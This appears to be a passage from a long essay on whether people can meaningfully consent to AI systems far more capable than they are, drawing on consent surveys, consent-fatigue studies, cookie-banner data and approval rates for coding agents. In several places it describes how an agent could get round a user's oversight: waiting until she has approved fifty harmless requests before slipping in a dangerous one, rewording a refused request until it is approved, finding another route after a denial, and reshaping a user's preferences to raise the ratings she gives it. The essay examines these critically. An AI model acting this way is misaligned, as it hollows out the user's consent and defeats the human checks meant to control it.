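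Respondents do not seem to have meant only that Ellen had said yes, because the woman facing the threat also said yes and most respondents thought she had not consented. Nor was the difference simply that they disapproved of the threat more, since people had rated it no more wrong than the lie about being married.

Respondents also thought that consent given because of a lie had some moral effect. In another version of the bunion story, the surgeon got the patient to agree by lying about her insurance. On a scale from 1 to 7, respondents rated their agreement that he deserved punishment for operating against her wishes at 5.0 in this version and 6.2 when she had refused.

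The lies that most people thought defeated consent were about what the act was. In one story from an experiment with 604 people, Brett volunteers for a medical examination in front of students because he wants to help them learn. The professor lies to him either about whether the students will learn anything new or about which part of his body the examination will involve. People thought the lie about learning mattered more to Brett, but that the lie about the body part did more to undermine his consent.

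It is hard to say in general which facts belong to the act itself. In a later chapter, *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation*, Sommers (2023) tried to identify these facts using two linguistic tests of how people describe actions. Only one test predicted judgements of consent.

If the same pattern holds for cars, most people would say that Ruth consented even if the seller lied about whether the wheelchair would fit, but not if the seller delivered a different car. DeGrazia and Millum's account is stricter. The surgery results cast doubt on their expectation that most people would agree that Diego had not validly consented to the osteopath's dangerous twist. Their account may still be right, but they cannot assume that most people share it.

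Sommers points out that surveys measure what people think, not what is morally right. The respondents may be wrong about the termites, just as many people are wrong about probability. Their answers are evidence about the ordinary concept of consent, which matters because jurors often have to apply that concept with little guidance. But they are weak evidence about the capability gap, because none of these stories varied how clever or persuasive the deceiver was.

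### Whether the answers come in degrees

If people used the whole slider, this would suggest that they see consent as a matter of degree. Sommers reports that answers to the story about Ellen clustered at the extremes. Of the 100 respondents, 32 answered 100, the most common answer, and four answered 0. But the other 64 chose something in between, so the answers do not fit a simple yes-or-no view either.

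An average can also look graded when individual judgements are not. In the HIV story, the average rating of whether the woman consented was 49, with a standard deviation of 42. The standard deviation would have been close to 0 if everyone had thought she half consented, about 29 if answers had spread evenly along the slider, and 50, the maximum, if half the respondents had answered 0 and half 100. So people mostly disagreed about whether she had consented, rather than agreeing that she had partly consented.

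Judgments of consent look more graded when competence varies. Demaree-Cotton and Sommers asked 364 people about someone who agrees to surgery, sex or a police search. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average consent rating was 6.0 when he thought the decision through, 6.4 when he could have done so but didn't bother, and 4.8 when he was incapable of it, which is still above the midpoint. The ratings in the last case had a standard deviation of 1.4. It would have been almost 3 if people had split between 1 and 7. However, each person's rating was the average of three answers, which could make yes-or-no opinions look more moderate.

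Their second experiment, with 384 people, is closer to Ruth's problem. Depending on the version, a patient called Marvin agrees to surgery that is wrong for him because of an impulse, a superstition, peer pressure, or missing information that he could have had. When he was capable of deciding better, his average rating was 5.9, not detectably lower than the 6.2 he got for deciding well. But in these stories Marvin could have decided better, so they do not show what people would say about a persuader whom no ordinary adult could resist.

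These scales also cannot distinguish a belief that consent is partly valid from uncertainty about whether it is valid, so even answers spread evenly across the scale would not show that people believe consent comes in degrees.

A yes-or-no question can also hide differences that appear on a slider. Sommers asked people to imagine serving on a jury and decide whether the bunion surgeon had committed battery, meaning that he touched the patient without authorization. On the slider, the average was 52 when he had lied to get her agreement and 69 when she had refused. When respondents had to vote yes or no, 60% found him liable when he had lied and 69% when she had refused, a difference that could be due to chance.

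### Scores of competence and understanding

Doctors face a similar problem when they must turn a patient's abilities into a yes-or-no finding. A widely used interview, the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment, is based on what Bromwich and Millum call the "four abilities" model. The patient must be able to understand the relevant information (scored out of 6), appreciate how it applies to her (out of 4), reason about her options (out of 8) and communicate a choice (out of 2).

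The interview has no pass mark, so the doctor must judge whether a patient's scores are high enough for the decision. A doctor who accepts the sliding scale of competence will require higher scores when more is at stake. If 20 of 100 patients scored exactly 4 for understanding, raising the required score from 4 to 5 would reclassify those 20 as incompetent, although nothing about them had changed.

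Data can inform the choice of where to set the cut-off but cannot settle it. Bromwich and Millum cite a study of children that used the research version of the interview and found that competence was unlikely below the age of 9.6. Excluding every younger child would still exclude some who are competent, and a lower limit would admit more who are not, so choosing a limit requires a judgement about which mistake is worse. A particular cut-off would be easier to defend if scores fell into a low group and a high group with almost nobody in between, but even then the scores would not show that the low group lacked the right to decide.

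Like other checks on competence, the interview offers little protection against a very persuasive party, because none of its four scores measures how well someone resists influence.

### A threshold that nobody wants to enforce

Laura Beskow's team simplified the consent form for a biobank, which stores blood and tissue for research, and tested readers with 21 true-or-false questions. The average score was 83%, but only 20% of readers got everything right. The team has also let people who made mistakes reread the relevant part of the form and try another question. According to an essay on the website Bioethics Today, only about two-thirds could then give informed consent if the standard was a perfect score.

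*Exploring Understanding of "Understanding"* (Beskow and Weinfurt, 2019) drew on a panel of experts who had identified the information people need to grasp. Medical Xpress' *Study sheds light on importance of comprehension when obtaining biobanking consent* (2019) reports that the panel's experience suggests a threshold of understanding is hard to put into practice when missing it has consequences for people. Beskow suggests that understanding might be better seen as an ethical aspiration than a requirement.

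People who have joined biobanks also seem to doubt that consent should require understanding. In one study, they answered only about six of eleven test questions correctly on average. *Biobank Participants' Attitudes toward Requiring Understanding for Biobank Consent* reports that enrollees thought the information in the test was important, but did not think their scores should affect whether they could take part. They said that helping others mattered more than understanding the form, that the research carried little risk, and that only a small part of the information was essential.

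A 2019 commentary objects that people who want a threshold but no consequences for missing it are giving up on the threshold, because if valid consent requires understanding, consent without it is invalid. The logic is correct, but the objection may not apply to the enrollees. Someone who thinks only a few facts are essential can accept a threshold and set it far below a perfect score.

*Understanding, Communication, and Consent* defends a very low threshold of this kind, requiring no more understanding than DeGrazia and Millum do. In one example, a virgin called Ezra validly consents to sex although he has no idea what it will feel like. On this view, most of what a long quiz tests may be worth knowing but unnecessary for valid consent.

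Instead of excluding people who fail a test, a biobank could explain the form to them again, as Beskow's team did, before accepting their signatures. Most would eventually pass, and those who still failed would at least alert the biobank to a problem.

More explanation may not help when the problem is misplaced trust. The commentary gives the example of a patient who wants to know less about a study because he assumes his doctor would recommend only research that is good for him. A test could check whether he understands the study's purpose, but the commentary suggests having someone other than a doctor ask for his consent would probably work much better. Ruth may likewise skip the details because she assumes an AI adviser would suggest only a car that suits her. Someone with no stake in the sale could ask her whether she still wants it.

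## Records of approvals given without attention

Asking Ruth once more whether she still wants a £9,000 car takes little effort, and she will probably think before she answers. If somebody asked her about fifty purchases a day, she would soon say yes without listening. The number of requests alone can make her consent meaningless, even if nobody persuades her of anything and the person asking is no cleverer than she is.

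### How attention runs out

Suppose Ruth gives an AI agent access to her email and bank account to run her errands, and it asks for her approval before each action. On the first day she reads every request. Almost all of them are harmless, like paying for parking or moving a dentist's appointment, so her checking finds nothing. She starts to skim, and then to click "approve" out of habit, a decline in attention called consent fatigue. Since nothing seems to go wrong, she also trusts the agent more, which gives her another reason not to check.

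The growth in trust is the most troubling step, because Ruth's evidence gets worse as she checks less. If she approves a harmful request and the harm stays hidden, it looks to her like another success. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users, one of whom had checked a system's work at first but stopped once it seemed to be doing a good job. They then gave 36 people programming tasks and a coding agent that sometimes produced defective code. Participants readily noticed defects that caused a visible failure, but often missed silent ones while feeling confident.

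Giving requests less attention can be sensible. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and each takes 30 seconds to read, Ruth would need more than eight hours to read them all. She might reasonably decide to allow all the agent's small payments, and her consent to them could then be as valid as her consent to a standing order at her bank. But if she has made no such decision and approves requests without reading them, she fails even DeGrazia and Millum's undemanding test, which requires her to understand what she is allowing.

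A log of a user's clicks would look the same whether or not she paid attention to what she approved. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about the permissions they give to AI agents. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as evidence of a stable preference, since the approvals may reflect fatigue.

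### Terms that almost nobody opens

In *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print?*, Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014) tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies. Only one or two shoppers in 1,000 opened the licence agreement, and most of those read only a small part of it.

In *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"* (2022), Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch invited 500 Americans aged 50 or over to join NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Of these, 77.6% agreed to the privacy policy without opening it. Everyone then had to open the terms of service, which would take at least 16 minutes to read. Participants spent an average of 81 seconds on them, and 83.4% agreed, although one clause required users to hand over a kidney or other "redundant organ". In an earlier version with 543 students, 98% missed the planted clauses, one of which required them to give up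 their first-born child.

Some of those who agreed may have seen the clause and assumed that no court would enforce it. Still, nobody would say that 417 people had consented to give up an organ. Their agreement to join the network may well have been valid, so a person can validly consent to one thing but not another with the same click.

These figures do not show that repeated requests caused the neglect. Pew Research Center's *Americans' attitudes and experiences with privacy policies and laws* reports that a quarter of US adults are asked to accept a privacy policy almost daily. But a document that takes half an hour to read would deter most people even the first time they saw one.

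### Cookie banners

Cookie banners are short, so length is a weaker excuse for ignoring them. After the General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, more than 60% of popular European websites displayed them, according to *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), and users quickly tired of them.

Jha, Trevisan and colleagues (2024), in *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms*, analysed more than 20 million choices people made on real cookie banners. Over 60% of users refused tracking cookies when they could do so with one click. When refusing took more than one click, about 90% accepted. Jha and colleagues conclude that most people just wanted the banner to go away, which would mean that many of the refusals were no more considered than the acceptances.

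The users who saw different banners often lived in different countries, so design may not explain the whole difference. But experiments also suggest that design affects consent. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on privacy rules, reports that removing the opt-out button from a banner's first page raises consent by 20–30 percentage points.

In *Designing Consent*, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2025) found a smaller effect when they randomly varied the banners that American volunteers saw during a week of browsing. Hiding the "reject all" button reduced rejections by 9.4% in ordinary browsing and by 17.8% on websites the researchers asked them to visit. Changing the order or colour of the buttons made little difference. Many people closed the banner, and 52.2% of participants thought that closing it meant refusing, although most American websites treat it as acceptance.

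Hiding the button that rejects cookies works because people want to get on with what they were doing, even though it gives them no reason to accept. A company needs very little skill to take advantage of that impatience.

### Why a high approval rate proves little

Trained professionals with much more at stake also dismiss many of the warnings they see. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49% to 96% of drug safety alerts, which warn that a prescription might harm the patient. Some of these overrides were surely careless, but a doctor may also override an alert because she knows about the risk and has good reason to accept it.

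Approval rates for AI agents are even higher. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users approved 93% of these requests. By August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were approving by reflex, which may be true but can't be established from the approval rate alone.

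Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are harmful. A careful reviewer refuses exactly those 30, while another reads nothing and refuses 30 at random.

| Reviewer | Requests approved | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 970 | 30 | 0 |
| Refuses 30 at random | 970 | about 1 | about 29 |

Both reviewers approve 97% of requests, but the random one refuses 3% of every kind, so it would refuse an average of 0.9 out of 30 harmful requests. To tell the two apart, a researcher needs to know which requests were harmful, and the easiest way to know is to plant some harmful ones.

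Anthropic showed 1,053 paid testers a permission request for a clearly dangerous command partway through a coding session, and only 13.6% refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session, but about 5% after 50 or more requests. Real users refuse 3% of requests, and someone who refused at that rate at random would have caught 3% of the dangerous commands.

The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic was also making the case for replacing these requests with an automated check. But the result fits what developers report about themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the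 agent's code, not significantly lower than the 67% among the rest. So even conscientious people may check an agent's finished work but pay little attention to what it does along the way.

An attentive user can still give a bad approval if the request doesn't tell her what she is allowing. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the request was uninformative.

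People seem to look more carefully at requests they can understand. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for approval, although some of those rejections may only mean that the user wanted a different approach. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) described an agent's actions in plain language to people who did not work in software. They had to decide on each of 18 actions, and they stopped 60% of the seven that exceeded the user's request. That is far better than 13.6%, but the session was also much shorter and the actions were different, so the plain language may not explain the whole difference.

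### Asking less often

The obvious remedy is to ask for approval less often. An agent can work without asking for approval if it runs in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reported that sandboxing cut the number of requests in Claude Code by 84%. However, somebody has to set up the sandbox correctly, and a task that needs the internet may not work inside it.

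People could make one choice about cookies in their browser instead of choosing on every website. Farronato and colleagues found that dealing with a banner takes 7.34 seconds and that their participants visited 53 websites a week, which adds up to about six and a half minutes if every website has a banner. They estimate that a single choice would be worth $3.70 a week more to each user than even the best-designed banners. Users could no longer choose differently for different websites, but the estimate suggests that even those who want to would gain overall.

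Ruth could also write standing rules for her agent, such as "never delete anything" or "ask before spending money". Yan compared such rules with asking the person to approve every action, and with a model that let some actions through and sent the rest to the person.

| Who decides | Requests per person | Excessive actions stopped | Excessive actions approved when the person was asked | Total time |
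|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person, every time | 18.0 | 60% | 40% | 142 seconds |
| A model, then the person | 10.0 | 54% | 46% | 120 seconds |
| The person's own rules | 10.9 | 40% | 67% | 129 seconds |

The standing rules reduced the number of requests but gave the weakest protection. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most decisions, and then approved two-thirds of the excessive actions they saw. Selection may explain part of that high rate, since the most cautious people had chosen "never" and did not see those requests, but it cannot explain why the rules stopped fewer excessive actions overall.

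The screening model removed eight of the harmless actions and sent all seven excessive ones for approval. People who saw the screened requests approved slightly more of the excessive actions than people who saw all 18. They should have been more careful if harmless requests wear people out, but 18 requests may be too few to tire anyone.

### Checking only what is risky

An automated check can also block risky actions itself. Anthropic's auto mode does this, and in August 2026 the company began making it the default for many Claude Code users. Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted for its testers, and its performance did not decline over a session. In an earlier evaluation, it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had done more than its user wanted, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

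In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the automated check correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Fatigue doesn't affect an automated check, but the check must still determine what the user's approval covers, so Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves.

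### Grouping requests and slowing people down

An agent can also ask for approval of a whole plan instead of each step. This gives the user something meaningful to read, and the high rejection rate for plans suggests that many users do read them. But one approval may then cover steps that neither the user nor the agent foresaw. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment in which 48 participants preferred to confirm at points during a task instead of once at the end. That preference doesn't show whether people catch more mistakes this way.

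There is less evidence that making people pause would help. NameDrop's users had to open the terms of service, and most still agreed to give up an organ. A shorter text may work better. Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch describe a study in which almost 80% of one group ticked a box without opening the linked policy, while people shown the 451-word policy on the screen spent close to a minute on it.

Reminders have a modest effect. In *The T&Cs lie over half of people tell* (2024), the British communications regulator Ofcom reports testing them on a simulated social network. Showing users a prompt while they scrolled raised the share who opened the platform's rules from 3% to between 7% and 9%. The prompt did not significantly change how many users reported or reposted content that broke the rules.

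A compulsory delay would also mostly hold up harmless requests. Five seconds on each of 100 requests a day is more than eight minutes, and annoyed users may switch the requests off. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions already start in a mode that skips permission checks. Levinson and Pozen cite a 2014 data protection article with a subtitle about how stronger legal protection may lead to weaker consent. That possibility makes it harder to choose between strict and lax standards.

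### Whether attention fades or switches off

The published figures mostly suggest a gradual decline. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises as they gain experience. Anthropic's account, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), reposted on the blog The Greek Courier, describes the shift as gradual and suggests that trust builds steadily.

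But an average can fall smoothly while each person changes suddenly. Suppose 100 users read every request until they click "don't ask again", and one of them clicks it each day. The share who still read requests would fall by one percentage point a day, although each user stopped reading all at once. This is plausible, since 62% of Claude Code users have either clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands or used the mode that skips permission checks. An individual user's consent may therefore become hollow suddenly, for a reason unrelated to the capability gap.

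The cause of the decline is also hard to identify. Anthropic notes that experienced users may have changed the settings to suit themselves, and the agent improved over the same period. Wu and colleagues point to records in which experienced users both approve more automatically and interrupt the agent more often, so some may have replaced one kind of supervision with another. Even the fall from 17% to 5% among Anthropic's testers may have more than one cause, because those who got through 50 requests may have been the fastest clickers from the start.

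Farronato and colleagues tested the effect of frequency by randomly assigning half of their participants to see a cookie banner at most every 10 minutes and the other half at most every hour. They found no significant difference in the two groups' choices. Years of banners may already have reduced both groups' attention, but the result is still a reason for caution about the first step in the mechanism, that repeated requests reduce attention. The evidence that people approve things without attention is much stronger than the evidence that repetition is the cause.

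If attention does fall during a session, a system that can predict Ruth's behaviour could exploit this without persuading her of anything, by waiting until she had approved fifty harmless requests before making the one she would have refused. If Ruth were like Anthropic's testers, waiting would cut her chance of catching a dangerous request from about 17% to about 5%. Each request could be honest and clearly worded, so an inspector who read them one at a time would find nothing wrong and would have to look at the order and timing of the whole series.

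## Whether consent rules for superhuman AI must block action or approve everything

If Ruth's agent could act only on approvals she had thought through, it would spend most of the day waiting for her. If any click counted, it could do almost anything. This suggests that no consent rule could work for an AI system far more capable than its users. Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows:

1. A strict standard lets a system act only if the person understands the action and decides free of controlling influence. People facing a superhuman system can rarely meet this standard.
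2. A lax standard accepts any approval in the required form. A superhuman system can obtain such approvals at will.
3. No standard lies between these two.
4. Therefore, consent rules for superhuman AI either block nearly all action or approve everything.

The conclusion follows if all three premises are true. The first two are partly true, and the third is the weakest.

### Too many decisions to understand

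Lack of time alone makes the first premise plausible. Suppose a system needs 1,000 decisions a day from Ruth, and she would take 30 minutes to understand each one. Understanding them all would take 500 hours. In an eight-hour day, she can understand 16 and leave the other 984 undecided, or she can approve all 1,000 by spending about 29 seconds on each.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) predicts that one user could have dozens of agents making thousands of decisions a day, too many for anyone to approve individually. Even before AI agents existed, people lacked the time to read what they were agreeing to. *Murky Consent* (Solove, 2024) cites a 2008 estimate that reading privacy notices would take a person about 201 hours a year.

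The assumption that each decision takes 30 minutes is less realistic, because most decisions are simple. Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 are like paying for parking and take Ruth ten seconds each. They would take two and a half hours in total, and in the remaining five and a half she could understand 11 of the 100 hard ones, at 30 minutes each. The strict standard would then block only 89 of the 1,000 actions, but those 89 probably include much of what makes a superhuman system worth having.

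Ruth could also get help from an adviser. In *Scaffolding informed consent*, Wilkinson and Levy (2024) argue that patients' autonomy depends deeply on what they learn from others, and that current approaches to consent often ignore this. If a good adviser cut the time for each hard decision from 30 minutes to three, Ruth could get through all 1,000 decisions in seven and a half hours. This would be tedious, full-time work, and the value of her review would depend on the adviser. If the agent wrote the summaries, it would also choose what she saw.

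Some decisions may be too complex for anyone to understand, however long they spend. For simpler decisions, Ruth could still meet the strict standard if the system did not use its advantage to control her.

### Whether a system can get any approval it wants

The second premise goes well beyond what experiments have shown. AI now persuades better than champion debaters, but just over half of the people who opposed a policy still did not support it after talking to the AI.

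However, a system needs little persuasive skill if it can keep asking. Suppose Ruth has a 10% chance of approving a harmful request, and the same chance each time the agent rewords it. After 22 attempts, the chance that she has approved it at least once is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. Salerno and colleagues point out that agents look for another way to finish a task after a user denies permission. A rule that one refusal is final would help if someone could recognize the later requests as versions of the first.

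In *Consent across power differentials*, Kumar (2024) asks how anyone can respect the wishes of a person they have a lot of control over. The stronger party can manipulate, even by accident, any sign that it is respecting those wishes. Kumar gives the example of a babysitter who knows from experience what a child will notice, feel and ask for in different settings. Suppose he will ask to draw if he sees his crayons, and to go out if he sees his boots. She has to leave something in view, so she influences his answer even if she only wants to do what he would like.

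A reader of Kumar's post compares this to how powerful people cannot avoid flatterers. If a boss forbids flattery, the flatterers learn to do it less obviously. Similarly, if the law required Ruth to pass a quiz before approving an action, a capable agent could coach her to pass it.

This does not establish the second premise, which requires that the stronger party can get a yes to anything. Kumar's problem arises even if the stronger party can change only some answers. The babysitter can get the child to choose drawing or the park, but perhaps no arrangement of the room would make him ask for the dentist. Still, the child's answer is poor evidence of whether he prefers drawing to the park, and a more capable party could presumably steer more choices.

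A system's ability to obtain approvals matters more if it has a reason to use it, and training can give it one. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose preferences an AI can change. In one example, an AI can expose Bob to conspiracy theories. He hates the idea beforehand, so the first exposure scores −100. It turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later exposure at +100. If doing nothing scores 0, five exposures score −100 + 400 = 300, so an AI that maximizes the ratings Bob gives at the time will convert him.

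Judging everything by Bob's original preferences would prevent this, but if he were already a conspiracy theorist, the AI would keep him one forever. Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives an AI could pursue when preferences change. Each either leads to undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and some of the cautious ones make inaction the only optimal behaviour in many settings.

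This is a close formal counterpart of the dilemma, but the failure of eight objectives does not prove that all must fail. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic because people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of whose preferences count when someone changes. This is less reassuring when the helper is superhuman, since human helpers rarely have the power to remake the people they help.

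### Replies to Kumar's problem

Kumar suggests the only true solution may be to reduce the difference in power as far as possible and make decisions jointly. One reader proposes that the stronger party avoid learning about the weaker one, as parents do when they respect a child's privacy, because people can't meddle in what they don't know about. For Ruth, this could mean a seller that keeps no profile of her. The seller would be less able to predict her, but perhaps no less able to persuade her, since personal details have added little to AI's persuasiveness in experiments.

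Another reader objects that giving up power can mean abandoning someone. A parent who made herself as helpless as her toddler would be a worse parent, and an adviser that knew nothing about Ruth could not warn her that her mother's wheelchair will not fit in the boot.

The same reader offers a different solution. A superintelligence could build the most accurate model it can of Ruth, correct it whenever she does something unexpected, and give it as much computing power as its own. It could then negotiate with the model as an equal, which might produce much fairer terms than a conversation with the real Ruth. But a sceptic points out that many people are very hard to model, and asks how inaccurate a model can be before it would be better to leave the person alone. Even a perfect model could not consent on Ruth's behalf, because it would only predict whether she would agree. She would also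 have no way to check the accuracy of a model that the other party had built.

A third reader accepts that a superior whose fundamental aim is the weaker party's well-being will sometimes act without consent, as a babysitter distracts a baby crawling towards danger instead of explaining the danger. On this view, consent assumes that each person is the best available judge of her own well-being, which is nearly always true among adult humans but might not be true when the other party is a superintelligence. The reader would still want the superior to offer a choice whenever the person could understand the options and wanted to decide.

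Kumar replies that this risks paternalism. As with the enhanced majority, judging Ruth's interests better than she does would not give the system a right to run her life. The proposal also assumes that the system cares about her. Asking for her consent is partly a way to protect her in case it doesn't, and she would lose that protection if the system could skip asking whenever it judged this best.

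### How the law handles the same conflict

Lawmakers have long faced a milder version of this dilemma. Levinson and Pozen distinguish the conditions that make consent meaningful, such as good information and freedom from pressure, from those that make it feasible, such as ease of reaching agreement. Reforms can improve either set of conditions but rarely both. Levinson and Pozen find four strategies that recur across American law, each with a counterpart for Ruth's agent.

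| Strategy | Example in law | Counterpart for Ruth's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Lower the standard | A click makes a contract even if the customer has no idea what it contains | Any click counts |
| Abandon consent | Copyright law lets people use some works without the owner's permission | The law allows some actions and bans others, whatever Ruth wants |
| Strengthen protective rules | European data law requires specific and informed consent that people can withdraw | The agent must explain each action before she approves it |
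| Change background conditions | Unions bargain with employers on workers' behalf | Customers share an adviser as skilled as the seller |

Lowering the standard is probably the most common strategy, because the alternatives require more resources. In 1970 the US Chief Justice, Warren Burger, explained that the criminal courts could cope with their caseload only if at least 90% of defendants pleaded guilty. Institutions that need so many agreements have a strong reason not to look closely at how they get them. Levinson and Pozen add that even poor consent can leave people some room to choose.

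Abandoning consent avoids the problem of bad approvals but gives up the choice that consent is meant to protect. Levinson and Pozen think the case for abandoning it is strongest where consent is mainly a means to some other end and keeps failing to achieve it. Data privacy may be an example, since the law could protect people's data mostly through bans and duties. Sex is different because consent is part of what makes it acceptable. By this test, Ruth would lose little if agents were banned from sending bank details to strangers, but she would lose something she values if a regulator chose her car.

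Making consent rules stricter often makes them too lax in practice. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* finds that some users let agents do anything because the alternative is answering hundreds of requests in a session.

Levinson and Pozen prefer the remaining strategy, which is to address the inequalities that make consent unreliable. Its drawback is what they call a consent–consent tradeoff. A union gives workers more bargaining power partly by charging fees to people who would rather not pay, so it improves collective consent by overriding some individual consent. If Ruth shared a negotiator with a million other customers, she might get a much better contract but lose the chance to arrange her own.

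### Solove's consent dilemma

Daniel Solove's *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* (2012) describes a related conflict. People's consent to the use of their data is often not meaningful, but the obvious remedy, paternalistic regulation, denies them a choice even more directly. The argument about superhuman AI leaves out this alternative, in which somebody else decides. If Ruth cannot validly consent to an action, it might still go ahead on another basis.

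In *Murky Consent*, Solove rejects the assumption that the law must either recognize consent in full or not at all. He thinks most consent in privacy law is a fiction, and that making people click "accept" can do harm by giving companies more confidence in permission they never really received. His solution is to let doubtful consent grant only a weak and revocable licence, subject to four duties:

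- The company must not obtain consent by trickery, and must use more careful methods as the risk rises.
- It must not use data in ways that people would not reasonably expect.
- It must put people's interests before its own.
- It must not expose them or society to unreasonable risk.

This is a clear counterexample to the third premise, because it leads to neither blanket refusal nor blanket approval. Ruth's click would permit her agent to do what she could reasonably expect, such as paying her usual bills, but not to sell her medical history, even if a clause on page 40 allowed it.

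Most of the protection comes from the duties, however. Somebody must decide which risks are unreasonable and whether the agent put Ruth first, and Solove says that regulators cannot leave this to the companies. A regulator overseeing a superhuman system would face a capability gap too. She may have more time and better tools than Ruth, but the system could also try to persuade her.

### A robot that waits for informed consent

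Abram Demski starts from a very strict standard in *Non-Consequentialist Cooperation?*, an essay listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Consent* page. He imagines a household robot that does nothing until it is confident that its owner wants something done and understands the consequences. It sits and watches her because it assumes the warnings on the box told her it would. The instruction booklet advises her to begin by giving it permission to discuss her commands. Even then, it does not pry into her private life, because she would not expect that from a conversation about chores.

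Demski's robot may infer consent from what its owner's commands would lead her to expect, so she doesn't have to approve every movement of its arm. If it knows she likes cream in her coffee, for example, it adds the cream. It needs more confidence that she consents when more is at stake, so in practice it would ask before doing anything important.

Demski also limits what the owner must understand. She can send the robot to buy bananas without knowing how its walk will affect the weather, even though tiny disturbances may eventually determine which cities a hurricane hits. But if the robot chose its steps to cause storms that wrecked the economy, it would need separate consent for that. So the owner must understand only the consequences that matter to her and that she would not otherwise expect.

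Demski admits that the robot must still work out what its owner believes and wants, which may be as difficult as learning her values in full. One reader is more hopeful, because informed consent seems simpler than human values as a whole, and a reasonable approximation of it might be enough for good behaviour. It is also unclear whose consent the robot needs. Demski considers asking only the people an action affects, but an action that changed the whole future might then need everybody's consent.

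Inferring consent is itself risky. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the "consent inference problem" of whether a robot has a person's implicit consent when it infers her goals and acts on them unasked. Demski's robot has a better claim to consent when its owner has given a command that covers the act. If it acted on predictions alone, it could buy Ruth a car because it was sure she would like one.

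### Asking only about serious or irreversible acts

An agent could save Ruth's attention for the decisions that matter most. If 1% of her 1,000 daily decisions were serious, she could spend 30 minutes on each and finish in five hours. If 5% were serious, she would need 25 hours. In an eight-hour day, she could review at most 16 decisions, or 1.6% of the total.

Reversibility is a sensible way to choose them, because Ruth can correct a mistake if the action can be undone. Salerno and colleagues suggest making reversibility part of the permission decision, so that an agent would treat deleting a backed-up file differently from deleting one with no backup. For some especially sensitive actions, *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) proposes fixed software barriers that the agent's reasoning cannot override.

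This approach fails when harmless steps add up to a harmful result. Suppose an agent tells a decorator Ruth's address, tells a neighbour when she will be on holiday, and posts her front door code in a shared calendar. Each act looks minor, but together they let strangers into her house while she is away. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues more generally that judging an action may require information from outside it. A superhuman system would be unusually good at finding such sequences, so someone other than the system would have to classify its plans as a whole.

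### Letting weak consent count alongside other reasons

An agent with partially valid consent could act if it also had a good enough reason beyond that consent. This is an alternative to blocking everything, but if consent loses validity as the capability gap widens, partial validity helps least with the most capable systems.

It helps more if validity depends on the influence a system actually exerts, because a superhuman agent that held back might then need only a modest further reason. But Ruth would have to know that it had held back, and the agent should not judge how good its own reasons are.

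### Letting people change their minds

Solove regards the right to withdraw as essential because it gives people a way out even when their original consent was dubious. Kumar also thinks a single round of agreement is too simple a model, since respecting someone includes giving her room to notice what she missed and change her mind. Being able to withdraw also saves Ruth time, because she can let the agent start and review only what later worries her.

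Withdrawing consent cannot undo an irreversible act, and it may not even stop one in progress. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* warns that when a user revokes consent partway through a task, the revocation may not reach all the other agents working on it. An agent that has already passed Ruth's bank details to six services would have to get all six to stop. People who are affected by the task but never dealt with the agent have no consent to withdraw.

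More fundamentally, influence can remove the wish to withdraw. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, he will not ask the AI to stop. Carroll and colleagues also describe Alice, who tells her assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food, and later tells it to forget that and order a burger. She may simply have reconsidered, or the assistant may have soothed her worries about her health because that made her easier to satisfy. In the second case, the assistant partly caused her new instruction. A right to withdraw therefore protects people best against effects they can still recognize as harmful.

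### Consenting to general policies

Ruth could avoid most individual decisions by approving policies instead. If she spent eight hours on each of 20 policies that together covered everything her agent did, that would take 160 hours once, compared with 500 hours every day. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* recommends a similar arrangement. A user or administrator sets limits on spending and data access, and the agent asks for approval only when a request looks unusual.

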